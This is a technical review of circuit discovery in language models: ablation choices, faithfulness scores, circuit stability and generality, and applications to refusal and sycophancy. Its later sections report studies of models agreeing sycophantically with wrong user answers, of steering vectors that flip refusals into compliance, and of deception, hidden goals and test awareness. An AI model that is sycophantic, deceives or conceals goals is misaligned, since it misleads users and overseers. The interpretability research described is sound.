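MIB's scores are comparable with one another because they all use the same ablation. A different ablation can give the same circuit a very different score. Miller and colleagues identified six choices that a researcher makes:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to replace the outputs of nodes, single edges or whole paths
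- what to replace them with
- whether to replace them at all token positions or only some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a counterfactual one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They looked at seven earlier studies, including those that introduced IOI, Greater-Than, the docstring task and ACDC. No two made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the published IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%, using mean ablation of nodes at the token positions that the circuit specifies. These changes moved the score:

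| Change | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resampling instead of means | Lower, though the difference was significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate the means from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the giver first | Higher |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Much higher |

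Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at the specified positions comes closest to testing what Wang and colleagues claimed, because their circuit consists of specific edges at specific positions. Under that test the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit produced the behaviour more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues think researchers who had seen such scores might have included different edges in the circuit.

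A circuit's faithfulness score can depend on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. The average is 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so faithfulness is 89%. But the circuit recovers 75% of the difference on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and these average 137.5%. When the model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage for that prompt can become enormous. Miller and colleagues found a few percentages in the tens of thousands.

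Calculating the averages first, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids these extremes but hides how much prompts differ. Faithfulness for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore look faithful because it is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others. CMD can't detect this if f is calculated from average logit differences, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

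The correct circuit also depends on the type of ablation. Resampling can't detect an edge that carries only token positions, so such an edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. This is why ACDC recovered the full circuit for the fraction of "x" only after a switch to zero ablation. Miller and colleagues instead kept resampling and removed these edges from the answer key. ACDC and edge-level versions of subnetwork probing and HISP then all recovered the circuit perfectly.

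Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a single best circuit, because the ablation also helps define the task. With zero ablation, the circuit for IOI must include everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. With mean ablation over IOI sentences, the model's tendency to output a name is taken as given, so the circuit needs only what makes it pick the right one. This works only if the averages come from suitable prompts. In a discussion of their results, they agreed with a reader that averages over ordinary web text should behave much like zeros.

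Some choices do have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges. If a circuit specifies token positions, they recommend testing it at those positions. For most other choices, researchers can only state what they chose and explain which question it lets them address. Varying the search settings as well quickly increases the number of possible results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing several settings together yields many different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small.

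A search that optimises faithfulness can also exploit the ablation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes how a method that sets many nodes to zero or to their means could choose nodes whose effects cancel. For example, if one node adds 3 to the right answer's logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged. A very small circuit can then give the right output even though the removed nodes were important. The commenter suggests ablating nodes randomly instead of completely, which would make exact cancellation harder.

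### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often only need to know which of two circuits is better. A score could vary with the ablation and still rank the better circuit higher. Geng and colleagues tested this on four tasks with published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and acronyms) and on ten InterpBench models.

They compared circuits of equal size using two measures. Faithfulness was the KL divergence from the full model's output on 100 prompts, negated so that higher is better. Behavioural performance was how often the circuit's answers matched the full model's on 100 other prompts, including when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, they instead used the share of predicted years later than the start year. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness had lower behavioural performance.

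They first tested the score without a discovery method. They randomly replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each reference circuit, keeping its size constant. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits on the four tasks with published circuits, and 0.7–16.3% on the InterpBench models.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task, with different prompts, and compared the circuits that each method produced. These are the results for the four tasks with published circuits:

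| Method | Misranked pairs, resampling | Average loss in agreement | Misranked pairs, mean ablation | Misranked pairs, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The third column gives the average behavioural loss in the pairs misranked under resampling. These losses are small. Geng and colleagues tested each of the 100 prompts with three replacement prompts, so on IOI a loss of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. They also counted a pair as misranked however small the difference was, so some of these cases are probably chance differences between two sets of 100 prompts. EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than averaged 99.7% on the behavioural measure, which leaves very little difference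 between them to rank.

Some losses were much larger. In the experiment with altered circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling on the published-circuit tasks led to a loss of at least five points. Switching from KL divergence to logit difference or probability difference did not solve the problem. On the discovered circuits for the same four tasks, the share of pairs misranked under resampling was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference.

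The behavioural measure also comes from running the circuit with everything else ablated, so it is not an independent standard. Geng and colleagues always used resampling for it, so the two measures use different ablations in the mean and zero columns. The higher rates there partly repeat the finding of Miller and colleagues that different ablations give different results. In the resampling column, both measures use the same ablation and differ only in the prompts and in how they score the output. KL divergence responds to changes across the whole vocabulary, while agreement depends only on the chosen answer. A small shift can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a large shift elsewhere in the vocabulary may leave it the same.

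Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion, meaning that the circuit's components receive inputs they would never get in the full model. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a behavioural loss of at least half a point. They then restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and checked whether faithfulness now ranked the better circuit higher. For each pair, they tried up to ten random sets of connections at each of five sizes.

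In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one set corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the excluded inputs to a single component. Some of these cases used resampling, where every replacement is a real activation from another prompt.

The experiment shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the original mistakes. With up to 50 attempts per pair and an average difference of only 3.4 points, some rankings might reverse after almost any change to these signals. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to correctly ranked pairs and count how many rankings reverse.

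Restoring signals can't replace the faithfulness score either, because the restored signals may give the circuit information that it couldn't compute by itself. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without changing the conditions in which it works. Until someone solves this, faithfulness is more useful for rejecting bad circuits than for choosing between good ones. On one InterpBench model, EAP's circuits agreed with the full model on only 26% of answers, while EAP-IG's agreed on all of them. That gap is far larger than the one or two points that typically separated the misranked pairs.

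## Checking that a circuit is stable, unique and general

A benchmark score measures one circuit, found on one set of prompts. Researchers need separate tests to check whether slightly different prompts would have led to the same circuit, whether another circuit would score just as well, and whether the circuit still works when the sentences change.

### Stability: running the search again

The usual test of stability is the bootstrap. A researcher draws a new set of prompts from the original one, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then runs the search again on the new set, repeats both steps many times, and compares the resulting circuits.

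*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* applied this test to EAP-IG with 100 resampled datasets per task. It also repeated the search on newly generated prompts and on paraphrases. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

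| Task and model | Circuit error, bootstrap | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new prompts | Overlap, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
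| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average bootstrap overlap is above 0.8. Only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, and that result looks suspicious because the reported KL divergence from the full model is exactly zero, yet the circuits disagree with the model on 8% of prompts.

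The low overlap figures for Llama on IOI are weak evidence that good circuits are unstable, because the Llama circuits reproduce the full model's behavior poorly. In a comparison of several settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. In circuits this small, changing a single edge also has a large effect on overlap. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers it to 6/8, or 0.75. The fairest test in the table is IOI in GPT-2 small, where the circuits mostly work. An overlap of 0.67 there means that two circuits of equal size share about 80% of their edges.

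Another odd result is that resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, circuit error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new prompts. Resampling alone shouldn't make the error four times as high, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts. The study instead concludes that the mechanism is somewhat more robust to rewording than to sampling noise.

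Part of the instability comes from differences between prompts. With exact patching on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With EAP, it often exceeded the average. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise. For example, if the standard deviation equals the average, using 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the average. Strong edges should therefore stay in the circuit from run to run, while edges near the cut-off move in and out of it.

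In another experiment in the study, the researchers varied several search settings together and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, but four appeared in more than 80%. The two most common edges ran from MLP 10 to the output and from MLP 9 to MLP 10, and both fit the published analysis. An overlap figure treats all edges alike, so it can be low even when the circuits share a stable core like this one.

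Statistical tests of a single circuit don't address this problem. According to the same study, the hypothesis tests that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024 assess the faithfulness of a fixed circuit. A circuit could pass such a test even if the next search would return a different one.

### What a stability guarantee covers

One response to unstable edges is to leave them out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this idea into a procedure that works with any discovery method:

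1. Delete each prompt with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining prompts and record which edges it picks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep an edge if the method picked it in more than a share τ of the runs. Rule it out if the method omitted it in more than a share τ. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the final circuit.

The procedure comes with a guarantee about what happens if somebody adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts. A run is unaffected if it happens to delete every changed prompt, which has probability pʳ. The changes can therefore move an edge's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that started above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 1/2. Solving for the largest whole number r gives

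r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.95, r is 9.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged after up to r edits, but their proof shows only that an edge's majority can't flip. The edge's share of the votes can still fall below τ. With τ = 0.9, p = 0.99 and 50 edits, for example, it could fall from 0.9 to about 0.51. A new run of the procedure would then abstain, and the edge would disappear from the circuit.

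They tested the procedure on GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG and 100 prompts per task. The certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with fewer edges: 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30% on IOI, and 1% instead of 4% on Greater-Than. The stated guarantees covered 9 and 50 edits. The researchers chose the best of nine combinations of τ and p for each task, which may account for some of the reduction. The IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, four times as many as the published one.

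These guarantees required deleting 95% to 99% of the prompts, which leaves an average of five prompts per run at 95% and one at 99%. At 99%, about 37% of the runs would have no prompts. If those runs returned no edges, no edge could appear in more than about 63% of runs, and none would reach the thresholds of 85% to 95%. The software must therefore handle empty datasets in some other way, and the guarantee depends on how it does so. For instance, if it always kept at least one prompt, the derivation above would no longer hold exactly.

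Rewriting all 100 prompts counts as 100 edits, which is more than any of these guarantees covers. The guarantees also don't cover changes to the counterfactual prompts, metric or ablation. A circuit can also become stable by losing part of the mechanism. For example, if the model needs an edge for only one of the two name orders in IOI, the votes for that edge may split, and the procedure would leave it out.

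### Uniqueness: looking for another circuit

A search that finds the same circuit every time might still be missing others that work equally well. In a very small network, researchers can check this by trying every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then ran each circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed.

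A search of the network found 85 circuits that got every answer right. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. An explanation is identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics, if the criteria for a valid explanation allow only one. The explanation of this network is far from identifiable.

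When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates made no further significant difference. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so they might have fewer alternative circuits than these networks. However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

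These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so many of the 85 probably contain others. But selecting only the sparsest explanations still left more than one.

Nobody can try every circuit in GPT-2 small, so *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for alternatives directly. The researchers learned a mask over the model's edges, with every excluded edge set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit:

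L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here R is the first circuit, |E| is the number of edges in the model, and σ(lₑ) is roughly the probability that the new mask keeps edge e. Other penalties pushed the new circuit to be small and to do the task.

On IOI, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks, including docstring completion and several tests of grammar, two accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

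The researchers also ran 20 searches for each task. The 20 IOI circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6% but only 11 edges in common. The searches did converge on a small core, although the paper takes the small overlap as evidence against one. Random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and the 11 shared edges alone exceeded 90% accuracy when the researchers set everything else to zero.

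### Redundancy in the model or a weak definition?

Most of the evidence suggests that the overlaps are this low because the test for a circuit is too easy to pass, though they could instead mean that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for IOI.

The researchers reduced the 11 shared edges to three, which run from the embedding to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This circuit is 86.7% accurate on IOI. In the full model, head 10.7 is a negative name-mover head that lowers the score of "Mary". In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds the head's queries or keys, so it has no basis for preferring one position over another. It probably averages over the whole sentence and suppresses "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a different mechanism from the one Wang and colleagues found in the full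 model.

A stricter requirement also makes the circuits more alike. In a test with edge pruning, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06 when circuits were rewarded only for the right answer, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. On docstring completion, the lowest overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.34.

The two IOI circuits with 96 shared edges also don't behave like independent mechanisms. Removing the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, but the model's accuracy drops to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. The second circuit works alone, but it doesn't take over when the first is missing, which weakens the paper's claim that both support the task during normal operation. The search favored circuits whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains the drop in accuracy.

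The paper's own explanation is mathematical. A model's output is approximately a sum of contributions from its edges, and there are so many subsets of edges that many of them will add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer scores well above the alternatives, small differences between these totals don't change the answer. This argument explains why many accurate circuits exist, but it doesn't show that the model uses each of them.

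A good control would be to repeat the search on a model with shuffled weights, the test that exposed false positives in Conmy and colleagues' comparison. If the search also found several accurate circuits there, finding them in GPT-2 would be weak evidence of how GPT-2 does the task.

Real redundancy still accounts for some of the variation, since ACDC's choice between interchangeable edges depends on the order in which it tests them. When the researchers changed the order in which ACDC tested heads on IOI, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. Those runs used counterfactual activations rather than zeros.

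So the 4.1% overlap is probably mostly a result of the lenient test and partly of redundancy. Someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism needs a unique explanation, but Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may not.

### Generality: testing on other prompts

One result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests that IOI may not be a single task. With the three core edges banned, the researchers could not find a circuit above 80% accuracy for IOI as a whole. They did find accurate circuits without these edges when they searched separately on sentences that mention the recipient first and sentences that mention the giver first.

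Rai and colleagues tested this kind of difference systematically. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. The IOI variants changed the name order, used the passive voice, added a third person or an extra sentence, or replaced the names with letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". They ran EAP-IG on each variant, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested each circuit on related variants. The measure is the shortfall in faithfulness:

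Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Cᵢ is the circuit found on variant i, and Dⱼ is the test set for variant j. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than a bootstrap estimate of the variation due to the choice of test prompts.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
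| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The counts combine GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on recipient-first sentences had a faithfulness of 0.52 on giver-first sentences, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on giver-first sentences. The giver-first circuit lost little on recipient-first sentences, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.59 for the circuit found on them. A researcher who tested only one direction could therefore easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether the circuits generalize.

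Replacing names with letters was the only change that failed in both directions in all three models:

| Model | Name circuit on letters | Letter circuit on letters | Letter circuit on names | Name circuit on names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The transferred circuits still recover more than half of the behaviour, so the two versions probably share much of their mechanism.

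Some of the other failures are less convincing. In one entity-binding test on Qwen, the prompt lists eight boxes. On questions about the third box, the circuit found using questions about the eighth box had a faithfulness of 0.96, while the circuit found using third-box questions scored 1.08. Rai and colleagues count this as a failure because 0.96 is lower than 1.08, but 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1.

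Their allowance for chance also covers only variation in the test prompts, not the instability of the search. Circuits from two separate halves of the same variant had an average overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so their edges differ only slightly more than those of two circuits for the same variant. Only the seven pairs that failed both ways had a clearly lower median, 0.45.

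### When one circuit covers two tasks

The same researchers also showed that a faithful circuit can combine separate mechanisms. They ran EAP-IG on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding, using Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

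The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, although the arithmetic circuit failed on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit failed on arithmetic. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would not know that it contained two mechanisms. A mixed circuit doesn't always do well on both tasks. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, it scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding.

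A researcher might well pool sentence types without realizing that the model handles them differently. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts before searching for a circuit. They calculate edge scores for each prompt separately, cluster prompts with similar scores, and run the search on each cluster.

Clustering largely separated the two variants in the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. The clusters' circuits showed a clear division in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of clusters in advance, which they could not do on a task whose variants they didn't know.

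### What to report beside a score

A tester who reports a faithfulness score or AUROC should also report:

- **The average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples**, with the circuits' size and error. The overlap between circuits from two halves of the data gives a baseline for later comparisons. A list of how often each edge appeared would show whether there is a stable core.
- **The result of a deliberate search for a second circuit**, using the same criterion as the first. The report should give the overlap expected by chance and the result of the same search on a model with shuffled weights.
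- **Faithfulness on each template separately**, and a table of how each template's circuit performs on the others. The table should show the raw scores, since a shortfall can hide the fact that the comparison circuit scored above 1.
- **The settings and how the tester chose them**, including the counterfactual prompts, the ablation and the size cut-off.

Resampling can be fast for methods that score each prompt separately, because the tester can save and reuse the scores. On an image model, finding 1,000 resampled circuits took Anani and colleagues about 2.4 times as long as a single search. ACDC has to start again for each sample, so at eight minutes per run, 100 samples of IOI would take about 13 hours.

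## Testing on larger models and safety-relevant behaviours

Most of the tests described so far used short templated prompts on GPT-2 small or small artificial models. Later tests can use a larger model, a harder task or a different kind of behaviour, and success with one doesn't imply success with the others. For example, Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning on a model with 13 billion parameters, but the task was to evaluate short logical expressions.

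### Larger models

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply circuit analysis to a very large model, DeepMind's Chinchilla. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers studied how it produces the right letter for a multiple-choice question once it has computed which answer is right. Activation patching still worked at this size and led them to a small set of attention heads and MLPs.

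Explaining what the heads did was harder. They seemed to rely on a signal for an answer's place in the list when the labels were the usual A to D, but this explanation was only partly right when random letters replaced them.

Bhaskar and colleagues later automated the search on CodeLlama-13B. They found one circuit for prompts that explain the task and another for prompts that give examples. Each circuit kept fewer than 1,550 edges, less than 0.04% of the model's total, and did the task about as well as the full model. The two circuits overlapped substantially. They could not check the individual edges because no one had published a circuit for this task.

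Many methods take too much compute to run on large models. Mueller and colleagues ran only gradient-based methods and information flow routes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, because exact patching, optimal ablation and uniform gradient sampling were impractical at that size. Researchers can check gradient estimates against exact patching on GPT-2 small, but they often lack the compute to do so on larger models.

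Pandey (2026) ran into the same limit in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a study of sycophancy in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Pandey traced connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Tracing them in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would have taken too much compute, so Pandey measured only each head's direct effect on the output.

Replacing the heads' outputs with averages disrupted the behaviour in Mistral-7B but not at 70 billion parameters, where patching in the heads' normal activations still restored it. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, which would produce both results.

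Even a sparse circuit becomes hard to read in a larger model. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, tested circuits with 10,000 or more edges. It calls 10,000 edges quite small because that is under 1% of the total, whereas 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small is about 325.

A method can also run on many models without finding much. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran EAP-IG on six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced CircuitKIT. On IOI and Greater-Than, every circuit recovered at least 91% of the behaviour when the researchers patched the rest of the model with counterfactual activations, but these circuits kept about 70% of the heads and MLPs. When they zeroed the rest instead, recovery ranged from 24% to 100%. For Gemma-2-2B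 on IOI, the circuit scored only 1.2 times as high as a random one of the same size.

### Harder tasks

MIB allows a comparison between easy and hard tasks in the same model. These are the CMD scores for the version of EAP-IG that blends token embeddings, where 0 is best and random edge scores give about 0.7:

| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
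| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

In Llama, the score is much worse on science questions than on IOI. The question format may explain much of this gap, because Llama's score is slightly worse on multiple choice, which needs no scientific knowledge, than on easy science questions. The gap could also mean that circuit discovery gets less reliable as tasks get harder, but Gemma's scores on IOI and easy science questions are the same.

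The counterfactual prompts also make the comparison harder. For IOI they change the names, which are what the task is about, but for science questions they change only the answer letters or the order of the answers. A component that recalls the relevant scientific fact may do the same thing on both prompts, in which case patching can't detect it. A good score would then show only that the method found how Llama picks a letter.

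When Llama generated answers freely, it got 71% of the IOI prompts right, compared with 93% of the easy science questions and 79% of the hard ones. By that measure, IOI was the hardest of the three for Llama, though it may sometimes have continued an IOI sentence with a sensible word that wasn't a name.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* gives a clearer example of a task less tidy than IOI. A model should predict a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing or event after "The bridge was flooded by the". Many words are acceptable, so the researchers compared the average logit of over 400 nouns for people with the average for a similar number of other nouns. The counterfactual prompt changes only the verb.

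Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges to reach 85% faithfulness, while the other three models, including GPT-2 small, needed 7% to 13%. Hanna and colleagues had looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges in GPT-2 small at the same cut-off, so the larger circuits probably reflect the task and not only model size. The circuits were stable across three discovery sets but transferred only partly to related tasks. The researchers searched for circuits only on pairs whose two prompts the model separated correctly, so the circuits describe only cases that the models handle well. Each model separated 45% to 50% of the pairs correctly, where chance is 25%.

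### What safety-relevant behaviours lack

The behaviours that matter most for AI safety usually lack at least one of the properties that make IOI convenient to study:

| Behaviour | One-token answer | Clean counterfactual | Reliable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The first words often reveal it, but they vary | A harmless request usually differs in topic too | Clearly harmful requests, in most chat models |
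| Sycophancy | Only on questions with fixed answers | The same question without the user's opinion | A wrong opinion, on some questions |
| Deception | No, and a false answer may be an honest mistake | Possible if researchers know what prompts the lie | Only when the prompt asks for a lie |
| Hidden goal | No, it may shift many answers slightly | Requires knowing the goal | Unknown in advance |
| Awareness of being tested | No, the model may never mention it | Requires knowing which details reveal the test | Unclear |

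Researchers have mostly responded by studying a version of the behaviour that fits the method. How much they learn about the original behaviour depends on how closely that version resembles it.

### Refusal

A common approach is to pair harmful requests with harmless ones. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, used 256 such pairs to compare models with different kinds of post-training. Unless the two requests are closely matched, patching between them also captures the difference in topic.

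Researchers also disagree about where to measure refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) measures it at the last token of the input. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses the first token that the model generates, arguing that activations at the end of the input reflect the request's content more than the decision to refuse.

Seth and colleagues reduced refusal to a single-token answer, using a dataset that pairs harmful requests (answer "No") with benign ones (answer "Yes"). On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, EAP-IG's circuit recovered 85% of the difference when they patched the rest of the model. When they set the rest to zero instead, the circuit favoured "Yes" on harmful requests, more strongly than the full model did on benign ones. A safety team that ran only the first test would misjudge what this circuit does alone. The circuit also contains 256 of the model's 364 heads and MLPs, so it hardly narrows down where refusal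 happens.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found a way to study whole answers. They used steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make it refuse or comply. Their method compares a steered run with an unsteered one:

1. Generate an answer with steering, and keep only the prompts on which steering changed a refusal into compliance or the reverse.
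2. At each position in the answer, give both runs the same text so far and find the token that each would choose next. Skip positions where they agree.
3. Score the edges with EAP-IG, using the logit difference between the two tokens, and average over positions.

Both runs use the same prompt, so they differ only in the steering and its effects. Recovering 85% of the effect took about 10% of the edges in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B, counting only edges from the steered layer onwards. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. These circuits show how a vector's effect spreads through the model, but they leave out the earlier layers, where the model may detect that a request is harmful. The Qwen circuit is also large, with 16,100 edges.

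In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits in models that had not yet had safety training. They learned masks over MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, leaving the attention heads intact. The training objective rewarded masks whose chosen neurons produced refusals to harmful requests and whose remaining neurons produced compliant answers.

The resulting circuits contain less than 1% of the models' neurons. With the other neurons set to zero, they refused 100% of the harmful requests in a separate dataset, while the full models refused between 16% and 48%. Removing the circuits reduced refusals to zero. On another dataset, removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

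The 100% refusal rate is a reason for caution, because a faithful circuit should refuse about as often as the full model. The search may have selected neurons that produce refusals when isolated, rather than the mechanism the model uses. The test also used only harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would get the same score.

Repeated searches on the same model gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.26. This is far above the roughly 0.004 expected for random sets of this size, but most neurons still differed. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) similarly found that two attribution methods agreed on only a small fraction of the most important neurons, yet editing either set made the models refuse, while editing random neurons in the same layers did not. Which method worked better depended on the model family. Refusal circuits, like IOI circuits, therefore seem not to be unique.

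### Sycophancy and lying

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) turns sycophancy into a task much like IOI. Each prompt contains a four-choice science question and ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be a letter. In the counterfactual prompt, the user states a wrong answer. The dataset includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the user's opinion and wrongly with it.

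They also added a control in which the user gives no opinion but two answers swap letters. The model should then answer with a different letter, so a head that matters in this control is probably involved in retrieving answers in general. A head that matters only when the user gives an opinion is more likely to carry information about that opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the last token's activations began to undo the sycophantic answer around layer 12, but undid the letter swap only from layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves an answer. Ablating a few of the early heads that carry the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on prompts without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread over more heads.

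The result held for some other prompts. On questions without lettered options, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", without suggesting an answer, a different set of heads suppressed the correct answer. A researcher who had studied only the first kind of prompt might have mistaken the heads found there for the model's general sycophancy mechanism.

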